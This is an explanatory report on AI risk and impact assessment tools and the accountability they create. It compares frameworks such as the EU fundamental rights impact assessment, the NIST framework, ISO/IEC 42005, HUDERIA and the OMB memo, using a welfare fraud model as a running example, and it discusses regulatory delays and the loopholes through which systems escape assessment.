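# Risk assessment tools for AI systems: how they hold developers to account and how mature they are

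## What AI risk assessments are and when they make anyone accountable

An AI risk assessment is a structured procedure for identifying what harm an AI system could do, how likely and serious that harm is, and what someone will do about it. It usually takes the form of a questionnaire, a scoring sheet or a review that ends in a written report. The people who complete it are mostly from the development team (those who design, build, test and release the system, including managers) or the organisation that uses the system. Some organisations assess their systems voluntarily, while others are required to. Canadian federal departments must complete a scored questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (the Canadian AIA), for automated decision systems. Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires certain deployers, meaning organisations that use an AI system, to carry out a fundamental rights impact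 assessment (FRIA).

Supporters of AI risk assessments hope to make developers answerable for what their systems do to people. A form cannot do that alone, because much depends on who receives it and what that person can do about a bad answer.

### Six terms and one example

Several terms overlap, and the same procedure can go by different names. An example helps to separate the terms. Suppose a benefits agency buys a model that scores every welfare claim for the likelihood of fraud. An investigator reviews each claim above a certain score, and the agency withholds payment until the review is finished.

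| Procedure | What it would involve for the welfare model | Who usually does it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | The agency lists what could go wrong (false flags, leaked data, fraudsters who learn to avoid the flag, bad press), rates each risk and plans a response | The agency or its supplier | Before launch, then at intervals |
| Impact assessment | The agency starts from the claimants and works out what a late payment does to a household, and which groups would face more of them | The agency, sometimes with claimants | Mostly before launch |
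| Evaluation | Testers run the model on past claims with known outcomes and count its errors | The development team or outside testers | During development and after updates |
| Audit | Auditors compare the model, or the agency's conduct, with stated criteria such as equality law | Usually outsiders | Usually after launch |
| Conformity assessment | The supplier shows that the product meets set requirements | The supplier or a certification body | Before sale |
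| Assurance | Any of the above, plus telling the people who must decide whether to trust the model | All of these parties | Throughout |

These meanings broadly match the definitions in the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), a guide for organisations new to the subject. In the guide, risk assessment covers damage to the organisation's own reputation, while impact assessment covers wider effects on equality, human rights or the environment. The two can give opposite results. If the welfare model mostly delays payments to people who never complain, the risk to the agency's reputation is low but the harm to claimants is high.

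Evaluation supplies numbers for the other procedures. The closest entry in the UK government's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* is performance testing, which measures a system against quantitative requirements or benchmarks set in advance. Suppose an agency receives 100,000 claims, of which 2,000 are fraudulent, and its model flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones. It flags 1,600 fraudulent claims and 4,900 honest ones, so about three in four flagged claims are honest. Testing can't settle whether catching one fraud justifies making three honest families wait for their money, so the agency has to answer that in its impact assessment.

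The label on an assessment is a poor guide to who carried it out, and "audit" causes the most confusion. Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK's *Examining the Black Box* (2020) separates two practices that share the name. A bias audit is a narrow test of one hypothesis, modelled on field experiments in which social scientists send out identical job applications under different names. An outsider could try a similar test on the welfare model, using claims that differ only in the claimant's nationality. A regulatory inspection is a broad check of a whole system against rules, and it needs the organisation's cooperation or legal powers to compel it. The German Marshall Fund warns in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* that an "audit" in legislation may mean a rigorous independent review or only a self-assessment. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (2021), a UK government body, considers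 independence "not strictly required" for open-ended work on risk.

### How a principle becomes a record

One of the UK government's principles for AI is fairness, which includes a rule that systems should not discriminate unfairly against individuals. That rule is too general to test directly, so an agency assessing a welfare model first has to turn it into specific questions. The UK government offers a usable set in its guidance on bias audits: what "bias" and "fairness" mean in this context, how the team will measure them, which management processes support the work, and how much bias, if any, is acceptable before deployment.

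For the welfare model, one such question might be how much more often the model flags honest disabled claimants than other honest claimants. The answer must give the two error rates, the claims on which the team measured them, and a limit that managers set before they saw the result. A named person must be responsible for the answer, ideally someone with the authority to delay the launch. The agency must also record which version of the model the answer describes, who approved it and when. The international standard on the subject, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), has separate clauses on allocating responsibilities, recording and reporting, approval, and monitoring and review.

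The wording of an assessment's questions also matters. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, advise against yes/no questions, which can reduce a checklist to box-ticking, and suggest asking engineers to describe how they assess ethical risk. For example, a team could truthfully answer "yes" to "Have you tested for bias?" after one afternoon's work.

Raji and colleagues, most of them then at Google, built a complete internal audit on this approach, with five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. During scoping, auditors review the product's purpose, ask whom it could affect and write a social impact assessment. During mapping, they record who worked on what and interview the engineers, so that a later reader can trace a decision to a person. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering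 for listing the ways a design could fail. Next they gather the documents on data and models, and sometimes find that the team never wrote them. Testing concentrates on the risks the auditors ranked highest. In the last stage, managers weigh the results against the company's ethical principles and may abandon the product.

Raji and colleagues illustrate the method with two invented clients. One wants a smile detector for photo booths. Even for this seemingly trivial product, the auditors find people it would exclude, including autistic people and people from cultures with different norms about smiling. The other client wants a tool to screen reports of child abuse, where a false alarm may break up a family and a missed case may leave a child injured or dead. Raji and colleagues treat the choice between those errors as a question about values, which nobody can answer before stating the organisation's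 values. The benefits agency faces the same choice when it sets its threshold.

Internal auditors are company employees, so they can see training data and intermediate models that outsiders cannot, but they also report mainly to colleagues and measure the product against principles the company wrote for itself. Raji and colleagues present the internal audit as a complement to outside scrutiny.

### Where the tools came from

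Impact assessments were in use long before they were applied to AI. In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 required federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before going ahead with it. Privacy impact assessments applied the idea to the handling of personal data, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation later introduced a similar exercise, the data protection impact assessment, for both public bodies and companies.

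Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, applied the model to automated decision systems in government. They wrote for the AI Now Institute, a research institute that had called on core public agencies to stop using unaudited "black box" systems. They thought the European data protection assessment fell short because organisations need not publish it and it includes no review by outside researchers. In 2019, Canada's Treasury Board, which oversees other federal departments, issued the directive behind the Canadian AIA, a questionnaire in which the points for each answer add up to a risk tier. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) report in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* that critics in Canada soon objected to the scored yes/no form as a shallow kind of accountability, because departments did not yet have to explain how a system worked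 or which metrics they had used.

### An actor, a forum and consequences

That objection depends on what accountability means. The most common definition in writing on algorithms comes from public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which can be a person, such as a minister or journalist, or a body, such as a parliament, court or audit office. The actor must explain to the forum what it has done and why. The forum can ask for more and judge whether the explanation is good enough, and the actor may face consequences as a result.

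Consequences need not mean a fine. Bovens prefers the word to "sanctions" because many ombudsmen have no formal power to punish and still obtain redress for people. The forum need not impose the consequence itself. An audit office, for example, can expose waste and leave parliament to apply the pressure. But in Bovens's view, unless consequences are possible, the actor is only handing over information.

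Suppose the benefits agency completes its assessment and files it on an internal drive. It has explained its conduct, perhaps under a legal obligation. But nobody outside the agency has the job of reading the explanation, asking why the agency chose its threshold, or judging the answer, and nothing happens if the answer is poor. Four of the seven elements on Bovens's list are therefore missing. Publishing the assessment would add transparency, which Bovens regards only as a precondition of accountability, because no particular forum has to scrutinise what the agency publishes. Consultation would give claimants a say in the design but no power to judge the agency afterwards. If a parliamentary committee can summon the agency's director, demand the error rates and get the model suspended, the same assessment becomes part of an accountability relationship.

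Impact assessments fit Bovens's view of accountability less well on timing, because he treats accountability as retrospective and agencies complete most assessments before launch. One can reconcile the two by treating the assessment as an account of choices already made about data, thresholds and safeguards, and by keeping it so that a forum can later judge the results against it.

Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2021) uses some of Bovens's terms to compare five older kinds of assessment: fiscal, environmental, human rights, data protection and privacy. It identifies ten components common to all of them: a source of legitimacy, an actor and forum, an event that triggers the assessment, a time frame, public access, public consultation, a method, assessors, impacts, and harms with a route to redress. Environmental assessment divides the roles most clearly. In 2014 Anadarko Petroleum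 (the actor) wanted to drill dozens of gas wells on federal land in Wyoming. It hired consultants (the assessors), who surveyed air, soil, water, wildlife and cultural remains and compared the plan with a smaller one and with no drilling. The Bureau of Land Management (the forum), which could refuse a permit, released the study and took public comments before deciding to grant one.

Assessments of algorithms often lack that separation. Researchers at Data & Society use the term "actor/forum collapse" for an institution that judges its own account, and call an outside forum "toothless" if it cannot order changes. A subtler failure, which legal scholars call legal endogeneity, occurs when the law lets companies choose how to demonstrate compliance and they gradually define the standard they have to meet. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill before the US Congress in 2019, would have allowed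 this. It would have required large companies to assess their systems, but, as Metcalf and colleagues point out, they could have kept the results private, and the bill created no forum to examine them.

Sources disagree on whether a voluntary assessment can make a company accountable. Bovens accepts that an obligation can be informal or even self-imposed, and gives voluntary audits as an example. Data & Society holds that voluntary commitments to auditing and transparency do not constitute accountability, because the people who make the decisions also judge them. These positions are closer than they seem, because Bovens's definition still requires that someone else be able to question the company and impose consequences for a bad answer. On either view, a voluntary assessment that stays inside the company does not make it accountable.

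A forum can also neglect its duties. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *A relationship and not a thing*, therefore add the public as a third party that can challenge both the regulator and the developer, usually through the courts. They see two obstacles to this in the United States. Developers write most of the documentation and so decide what it includes. Courts also look for injury to an individual. Robert Williams, whom Detroit police falsely arrested in a case involving facial recognition, could sue over his own arrest, but this gave him no legal way to get the biased training data banned. A wrongly flagged welfare claimant might likewise win back a payment without getting the model changed.

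### Impacts that stand in for harms

Even a strong forum sees only what the assessors have chosen to measure. Metcalf and colleagues argue that "impacts" are constructs, which the parties agree to use as measurable stand-ins for harms so that they can act. In Data & Society's example of a hiring algorithm, the impact is a difference in error rates between men and women, and the harm is unfair exclusion from a job. In the welfare case, the impact might be the 5% rate of false flags, and the harm might be an eviction after six weeks without money. The agency could lower the rate of false flags but make the harm worse, for instance by flagging fewer people and investigating each of them for longer.

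In 2018 Facebook commissioned the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility to carry out a human rights assessment of its role in Myanmar, from which more than half a million Rohingya had fled. The consultants interviewed about 60 affected people and other stakeholders, and reported effects on rights such as security, privacy and freedom of expression. They did not use the word "refugee" and, according to Metcalf and colleagues, mentioned genocide twice, once in connection with Facebook's removal of military officials from the platform and once in a passage on how the company might help provide remedies for victims. The consultants had followed the accepted method, which describes effects on rights in the abstract. Facebook itself then decided which findings to act on.

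Lower error rates would not close this gap, because a system can do harm while working as its designers intended. Data & Society calls this the specification dilemma and gives the example of facial recognition, which can lead to wrongful arrests when it is inaccurate but can deter people from protesting even when it is accurate. A welfare model with no false flags might still frighten eligible people out of claiming benefits.

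Measurement is still necessary, because a forum has to compare unlike harms and cannot act without agreed impacts. Metcalf and colleagues want assessors to justify each measure that stands in for a harm and to draw on several kinds of knowledge when choosing it. In environmental work, chemists know how a toxin moves through groundwater, clinicians know what it does to the body, and psychologists know how it affects children's learning. For the welfare model, the statistician who counts false flags would need a debt adviser and claimants to explain what a missed payment leads to.

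### What civil society organisations want

Civil society organisations, such as rights groups, unions and community associations that represent affected people or the public interest, want a say before a system comes into use and a remedy afterwards. The AI Now proposal by Reisman and colleagues would require public agencies to disclose their existing systems, and planned ones before acquiring them. Agencies would also have to assess the effects on different communities, open the systems to outside researchers, take public comments, and give people a way to challenge an inadequate assessment or a harmful use. The proposal includes systems that agencies get without buying them, because Palantir gave its analytics platform to the New Orleans police for free, which made it less visible to the city council. Data & Society adds that assessors should sometimes pay communities for the time and effort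 they spend on consultation. Where groups have no such channel, they turn to the courts. Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK cite the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, which took legal action with the group Foxglove to force an investigation of the Home Office's visa algorithms.

### Seven tests of maturity

A tool is mature to the extent that its results are consistent and well-evidenced, they change decisions, and outsiders can check and enforce them. Seven tests cover these qualities, and several correspond to failures that Data & Society found in older assessments. A tool could pass the first six and still leave nobody accountable in Bovens's sense.

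1. Coverage. The tool should lead assessors to the harms that people meet in practice, including those from a system that works as intended. Harms that nobody has turned into an impact go unassessed.
2. Consistent scoring. Two competent teams that assess the same system should reach roughly the same result. Otherwise the score may depend more on the team than on the system.
3. Sound evidence. Answers should rest on tests and documents that another person can examine. Assessors who cannot see proprietary details have to fall back on estimates.
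4. Participation. Affected people should be able to take part without personal cost, and early enough to alter the outcome. An organisation can hold a consultation out of obligation and ignore everything it hears.
5. Effect on decisions. Findings should be able to change, delay or stop a system. That requires good timing: an assessment can come before the team has settled the important features, or so late that nobody will alter them.
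6. Disclosure. People outside the organisation should be able to obtain the assessment and understand it. A long technical document can keep the public out almost as well as secrecy does.
7. Outside checking with consequences. A body independent of the developer should be able to question the assessment, reject it, and either order changes or see that someone else does.

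## Choosing a tool and deciding when an assessment is required

An organisation that builds or buys an AI system first has to find out whether any law requires it to assess the system. Most of the best-known tools are voluntary. In 2026 the EU postponed its requirement for fundamental rights impact assessments (FRIAs) by 16 months, and Colorado removed the impact assessment requirement from its AI law before it had applied to anyone.

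### Is an assessment compulsory?

The answer depends on where the organisation is, what it uses the system for and whether it is a public body. A benefits agency that scores welfare claims for fraud would be in a different position in each of these places:

- **European Union.** The agency would owe a FRIA from 2 December 2027. It almost certainly owes a data protection impact assessment already, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires one for automated evaluations of people that lead to decisions with serious effects on them.
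- **US federal government.** The agency would have to carry out an impact assessment if its use of the model counts as "high-impact" under a memo from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies.
- **Canadian federal government.** The agency would have to complete the Canadian AIA.
- **United Kingdom.** The government offers departments a toolkit and leaves them to decide whether to use it. Equality and data protection law still apply.

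*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, a legal article on public-sector deployers, argues that the FRIA is a minimum and that member states may demand stricter scrutiny before a public body uses a system. An agency should therefore also check national law.

An organisation that concludes it is not required to carry out an assessment should record its reasons, who made the decision and the description of the system they relied on. Otherwise, nobody can later tell whether the organisation decided it was exempt or overlooked the requirement.

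### What to assess, who does it and when

The organisation then has to settle what it is assessing: a model, the system built around it, a particular use, or the organisation's general way of managing risk. Take a supplier that sells the same fraud model to a benefits agency and a travel insurer. Tests of the model give its error rates on past claims. An assessment of the system adds the threshold that sends a claim to an investigator and the screen on which the investigator sees the score. But only an assessment of the use would find that the agency stops the income of families with no savings, while the insurer delays a refund for a lost suitcase. (Developers of the most capable models mostly assess the model itself, under their own frameworks.)

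A buyer can easily mistake an assessment of one of these for an assessment of another. For example, a supplier may hold a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The certificate means that the supplier has a process for assessing impacts, but the supplier can hold it even if nobody has assessed the model on welfare claimants.

The supplier knows the training data and test results, while the agency knows the claimants and what happens to them after a flag. EU law divides the work in a similar way. The provider manages the product's risks and shows that the product conforms, and the deployer carries out the FRIA. The deployer depends on the provider for much of its evidence and has little leverage to get it after signing, so the contract should give the deployer access to error rates, test conditions and known limitations.

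Who takes part inside the organisation also matters. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) recommends a team led by an "AI governance officer" and drawn from senior leaders, data teams, engineers, security staff, lawyers, subject experts and end users, including members of the public who use an AI product to get a service. A claimant scored by a model in the background doesn't use the product and may not know it exists, so a team could fill every role on the list without hearing from anyone in her position.

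An assessment should start when someone first proposes the use, while it is still easy to choose another design or drop the idea. The team should finish it before launch and reopen it when something important changes. The UK toolkit follows this pattern from the first idea to the system's retirement, and suggests reassessing after trial releases and after updates to the underlying model. It helps to name the triggers in advance, which for the welfare model might be a new version from the supplier, a lower threshold, or an extension to another benefit.

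### The main tools compared

| Tool and current version | Compulsory? | What it assesses | Who completes it | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 (January 2023) | No | The organisation and its systems | Any organisation that builds or uses AI | Throughout the system's life |
| ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) | No | A system and its foreseeable uses | Any organisation that builds or uses AI | Before use, then after changes or at set intervals |
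| HUDERIA (November 2024) | No | A system in its context | Public bodies and companies | Throughout, with repeated reviews |
| UK *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (September 2026) | No | A project or product | A mixed team in a public body | From first idea to retirement |
| OMB memo M-25-21 (April 2025) | Yes, for "high-impact" uses | A particular use | The US federal agency | Before use, then periodically |
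| FRIA (draft template, November 2026) | Yes, from 2 December 2027 | A deployer's use of a high-risk system | The deployer | Before first use, with updates |

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, organises its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) around four functions. "Govern" covers responsibilities and policies, "map" covers the context and the people affected, "measure" covers testing, and "manage" covers the response, including whether to go ahead. NIST deliberately sets no limit on acceptable risk, so two organisations can follow the framework and reach opposite decisions about the same system. An outsider therefore learns little from a company's statement that it "follows NIST" without knowing the limits the company chose. Users should also check the version, because the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on NIST to remove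 references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

ISO/IEC 42005 is closer to a procedure for one assessment. It covers intended uses, foreseeable misuse, and effects on individuals, groups and society. It also has the organisation define which uses are sensitive enough to need extra scrutiny. The standard is guidance, so an auditor cannot certify an organisation against it. Readers also have to buy it, which is inconvenient for a small charity that wants to check whether a company followed it.

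HUDERIA is the Council of Europe's method for assessing effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. A team first analyses the system's context to help decide how much further work the system needs. It then plans how to involve the people affected, assesses the risks to their rights and draws up a plan for mitigation and remedies. The Council's treaty on AI requires states that join it to have rules on managing such risks, but they can use another method. Of the voluntary tools, HUDERIA best suits an organisation mainly worried about harm to people outside it, though it takes more work than a risk register.

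The UK toolkit is a risk register with guidance, made up of a set of questions, a workbook and a dashboard. The questions cover nine categories, including finance, legal compliance, fairness, security, and whether people can contest a result. The toolkit defines a risk as a future event that affects "your objectives". Although the questions on fairness and redress consider the public, a team that takes this definition literally will record a harm such as a family's rent arrears only if it interferes with the department's aims. Teams score each risk for likelihood and impact, then compare the result with their organisation's "risk appetite", the amount of risk it has decided to accept. The Government Digital Service encourages departments to keep a central log of AI risks and share it with its officials. This helps government learn, but doesn't give people outside government access to the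 log.

OMB's memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), is the only compulsory scheme in the table already in operation. A use is high-impact if the system's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or other significant effect on someone's rights or safety. For such uses, an agency must test the system before deployment, monitor it, train its operators and give people a way to appeal. It must also complete an impact assessment covering the purpose and expected benefit, data quality, potential impacts, costs, plan for reassessment and an independent reviewer's findings. An official must accept the remaining risk in writing. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put these practices in place, and must stop high-impact uses that fall short.

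The memo also lets an agency's chief AI officer waive a practice for a particular use if following it would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The officer must track each waiver and report it to OMB. The officer is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency, which brings the scheme close to the actor/forum collapse that Data & Society describes. Agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, so outsiders can at least check whether a system is listed and whether the agency classes it as high-impact.

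These tools can be combined. A European benefits agency could use HUDERIA to analyse the harms, track them in the UK workbook, and enter the results in the FRIA template. It shouldn't complete several questionnaires in parallel, because the answers will become inconsistent.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the AI Act applies only to deployers of "high-risk" systems whose use is listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment, education, welfare benefits, policing and migration. Its first paragraph, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, requires a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) from bodies governed by public law and private entities that provide public services. It also requires one from any deployer that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. Critical infrastructure,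 such as the control of water or electricity supply, is exempt. A private employer that provides no public services does not have to carry out a FRIA when it sorts job applications with a high-risk system, although the system's provider still has duties of its own.

Article 27(1) lists six things that the assessment must contain. This is what they would mean for the welfare model:

| Required content | What the agency would have to write |
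|---|---|
| The deployer's processes in which it will use the system | Who sees the score, which score triggers an investigation and when payment stops |
| The period and frequency of use | Every new claim, daily, until the contract ends in two years |
| The categories of people and groups likely to be affected | Claimants and their dependants, with separate entries for groups such as disabled claimants |
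| The specific risks of harm to them, taking account of the provider's information | Rent arrears after a late payment, and a higher rate of false flags for disabled claimants in the supplier's tests |
| How the deployer will carry out human oversight | Which investigators can overrule a flag, their training and the time they have for each case |
| What the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaints | An emergency payment within days, a manager with the power to suspend the model, and a complaints route |

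A weak FRIA is easy to recognise in this form. For example, "Claimants may experience delays" doesn't identify a specific group or harm, and "a human reviews every decision" omits how much time the reviewer has for each one.

Article 27 sets no level of risk at which a deployer must stop. Under the GDPR, by contrast, an organisation that can't reduce a high risk must consult the data protection authority before it starts. The deployer only has to notify the market surveillance authority (the national body that polices AI products) of the results by submitting the completed template, and the authority doesn't have to approve them. Deployers may be exempt from notifying too if an authority has allowed emergency use of the system, for example to protect public security or people's lives.

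The duty applies to the first use of a system. In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier FRIA or on an assessment by the provider, which saves work when 20 municipalities buy the same product. This is risky if deployers interpret "similar" too broadly, since the same false flag may cause quite different harms in a city with a debt advice service and a rural district without one. If any of the six elements changes, the deployer must update the assessment.

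Many deployers will also have to complete a data protection impact assessment for the same system. Under the Act's original wording, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27* reproduces, the FRIA was to "complement" that assessment where the two overlapped. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the AI Act, now lets deployers cross-reference the data protection assessment in the FRIA or copy relevant parts into it. Formally, the change is modest because deployers must still meet every requirement of Article 27.

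In practice it could matter more. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by the digital rights network and eight other organisations, warns that deployers may simply assert that the data protection assessment covers everything. According to EDRi, such assessments concentrate on data security, and some effects on rights have nothing to do with personal data. For example, the agency's rule that payment stops during an investigation could leave a family without money even if the claimant's data is accurate and secure. *AI Omnibus* (2026), from the European Center for Not-for-profit Law (ECNL), is less concerned about cross-references, which ECNL had recommended, and stresses that the separate duty to assess rights was kept although some companies pressed to abolish it. A reader can test any cross-reference by checking which of the six required contents it supplies. Combined forms already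 exist, such as DPD en xarxa's 64-page *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, which has separate questions to establish whether the organisation needs each assessment.

### The draft template

The European Commission's AI Office published a draft of the official questionnaire on 16 November 2026. According to the Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the questions follow the structure of Article 27(1), and the office developed them with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. A draft explanatory notice covers who must carry out an assessment, when, and how this duty relates to the provider's obligations. Once the questionnaire is final, deployers will have to use it, and they will be able to fill it in online on the Commission's AI Act information platform.

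The public can comment on the draft until 15 January 2027. The AI Office also asked deployers to volunteer by 4 December 2026 to try the draft on one of their own systems, and may choose among the volunteers to get a spread of sectors, sizes and countries. If the office reports how their answers differ, the trial could show whether similar deployers give comparable answers.

ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, had asked for meaningful public consultation while the template was being developed and for guidance on carrying out the assessment. The Commission has now provided a draft notice and a consultation, but officials wrote the template's questions before consulting the public. Civil society groups have until mid-January to propose other questions, such as how a deployer found out what claimants think.

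### The Omnibus and the missing standards

The FRIA was due to apply from 2 August 2026, together with most duties for high-risk systems. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI* records that it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. Duties for the uses in Annex III now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, on 2 August 2028.

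Missing technical standards were a main reason for the delay. The AI Act states its requirements for providers in general terms, such as "appropriate" accuracy, and leaves the detail to harmonised standards from the European standards bodies. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, its system is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. In 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies to deliver the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council said the standards were still delayed, as were guidance and the appointment of national authorities. They argued that keeping the old date would have raised costs unjustifiably. They also told the Commission to have the supporting measures ready in time for the new dates.

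The heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, had asked for more in an open letter in July 2025. They called for a two-year pause and complained that the rules were unclear and overlapping.

EDRi and its partners accept that companies and public bodies needed help, but think it should have come as guidance, usable tools and properly funded authorities. In their view, the delay leaves people unprotected while AI spreads through welfare, policing and schools, and shows companies that they can reopen a law before it applies. They also object that the Commission relied on "reality check" meetings with industry and produced no robust impact assessment of its own. ECNL adds that in May 2026 the Advisory Forum, which the Act created to bring in outside views, still did not exist. The Forum has since been set up, and Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter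 #115*, reports that it held its second meeting on 16 November and elected one co-chair from a civil society organisation and one from an AI company. The EU's rights agency, FRA, had finished a study of high-risk AI before the Omnibus appeared, and welcomed simpler rules as long as they did not weaken fundamental rights.

The case for delay is much stronger for providers than for deployers. A provider without standards has to guess what will count as accurate enough, and a wrong guess can mean redesigning a product. A deployer such as a benefits agency doesn't need a technical standard to know who its claimants are or how a late payment affects them, and it could have answered most of the six points in August 2026 from its own knowledge. It would have lacked the provider's information on risks, an official template and, in some countries, an authority to notify. Those gaps were a better reason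 for some flexibility over the paperwork than for 16 months without a duty to assess.

Two other changes affect the quality of assessments. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. ECNL expects this to weaken FRIAs, because the people who write them may not know enough to challenge a supplier. Equality bodies and other rights authorities now request documents under the Act through the market surveillance authority, although they can still go directly to a company where other laws allow it.

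### Colorado drops impact assessments

Colorado's 2024 AI Act was the first comprehensive state law in the US on high-risk AI. Constangy, an employment law firm, writes in *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* that the Act would have required deployers of certain systems to run risk management programmes, carry out impact assessments and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. These duties were due to start on 30 June 2026. Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April, and the governor signed a replacement on 14 May.

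The Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), confirms that the new act repeals the 2024 provisions and re-enacts them with different requirements. *Colorado legislature again amends landmark AI law*, by the US privacy organisation EPIC, says the act removed deployers' impact assessments and risk programmes, the duty of care, and reports to the attorney general. For decisions from 1 January 2027, the law relies on notice, record-keeping and human review. People who receive an adverse decision also have the right to correct inaccurate personal information.

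This moves the work from the organisation to the person affected, and from before the decision to after it. A rejected tenant can have a wrong address corrected, but she can't tell from her own file whether the landlord's software rejects disabled applicants more often than others, and the state's AI law no longer requires the landlord to check. Even so, not all rights groups opposed the bill. Records of the Colorado General Assembly (2026) show that a representative of the ACLU of Colorado, a civil liberties organisation, testified in support.

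### How systems escape assessment

Many systems are never assessed, usually because of how someone has described them. Under the OMB memo, an agency can argue that a model's output is only a suggestion to the human who decides, and so isn't a "principal basis" for the decision. This argument should fail for the welfare model, because payment stops when the score crosses the threshold, before any investigator has looked at the case. An outsider should ask what happens to the person between the output and the human review.

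Article 6(3) of the AI Act gives providers a more formal way to avoid the high-risk requirements. A provider can declare that a system in an Annex III area is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk of harm and meets one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a human has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or does preparatory work for an assessment. No authority has to agree beforehand. Deployers don't have to carry out a FRIA for a system that isn't high-risk, so a company's decision about its own product can remove a public body's duty to do one.

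A system that profiles people is always high-risk under the article. The fraud model profiles individual claimants by scoring their likely honesty, so its supplier could not use the exemption by claiming that the model only does preparatory work for the investigator. ECNL fears that the Data Omnibus, a separate proposal still under negotiation in May 2026, could weaken this valuable limit. The proposal would narrow the definition of personal data, which could let companies deny that they profile anyone. The Commission has also drafted guidelines on the exemption, and Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* describes a consultation on them that ran until June 2026.

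Providers that exempt themselves must still enter the system in a public EU database. The Commission wanted to abolish this requirement, but civil society organisations helped to defeat the proposal. Instead, under the final Omnibus, the entry no longer has to list the countries where the system is available or summarise the provider's reasons. The provider must still state which of the four conditions it relies on, and document its reasoning before the system goes on the market. National authorities can request that document. A civil society group can therefore find the claim in the database, but has to persuade an authority to check it.

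Launching early is another way to avoid the duty. The high-risk rules do not apply to a system already on the market before the new start date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Under the Omnibus, if the provider has lawfully sold or put into service one unit by then, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. A bank that uses a credit-scoring product first sold in November 2027 may never have to do a FRIA for it. EDRi and ECNL expect providers to rush products out for this reason. Systems intended for public authorities lose this exemption on 2 August 2030, so a benefits agency that starts using its model in 2026 could run it for four years without a FRIA, though it would still be accountable for the model under data protection law.

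Some exclusions depend on the sector. The Act does not cover systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Omnibus also moved machinery from the Act's main high-risk regime to machinery safety legislation, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to that legislation by August 2028. EDRi worries about systems that set the pace of factory work or monitor workers, because machinery law deals mainly with physical safety. The move does not directly reduce the number of FRIAs, which cover only Annex III uses.

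Police and migration authorities have the widest exceptions. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for national security, whoever operates them, so whether a surveillance tool is assessed can depend on how the government labels it. Otherwise, police forces and border agencies must carry out FRIAs like any other public body. But in urgent cases, police can start using a high-risk system before an authority has cleared it, if they request authorisation during or straight after the use. AI components of the EU's large police and migration databases, including the Schengen Information System and the asylum fingerprint database Eurodac, have until the end of 2030 to comply if they are in service before August 2027.

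These authorities also register their systems in a closed section of the EU database, and need not include the summary of the FRIA that other public authorities must supply. Only the Commission and certain national supervisors, usually data protection authorities, can read the entries. A refugee organisation that suspects a border agency of using AI to score asylum claims will find nothing in the public register, whether or not the suspicion is correct. It can ask the supervisor to check the closed section, or search tender notices and budgets for evidence that the agency bought such a system.

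## Identifying harms: what the tools cover and what they leave out

To assess a system, a team first has to list the harms it could cause. The rest of the assessment depends on this list, because nobody will score, test for or prevent a harm that isn't on it. Most tools prompt the team with headings or questions, and the choice of headings affects which harms the team finds.

### Building the list

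Suppose a supermarket chain gets 50,000 applications a year for 2,000 shop jobs. It buys a filter that scores each application from the CV and a short questionnaire, and its recruiters read only the 10,000 with the highest scores.

The team starts by describing how the system is used, including what happens to the people it turns away. "The filter helps recruiters find the best candidates" is a poor description because it leaves out the 40,000 people a year whose applications the filter rejects before anyone reads them.

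Next, the team lists the affected groups. It should list applicants with career gaps, foreign qualifications or disabilities separately, since the filter may treat them differently from others. It should also include recruiters whose work changes, current employees whose records the supplier used as examples of good staff, and the workers who labelled the training data. People in these groups can often name harms that the team would miss.

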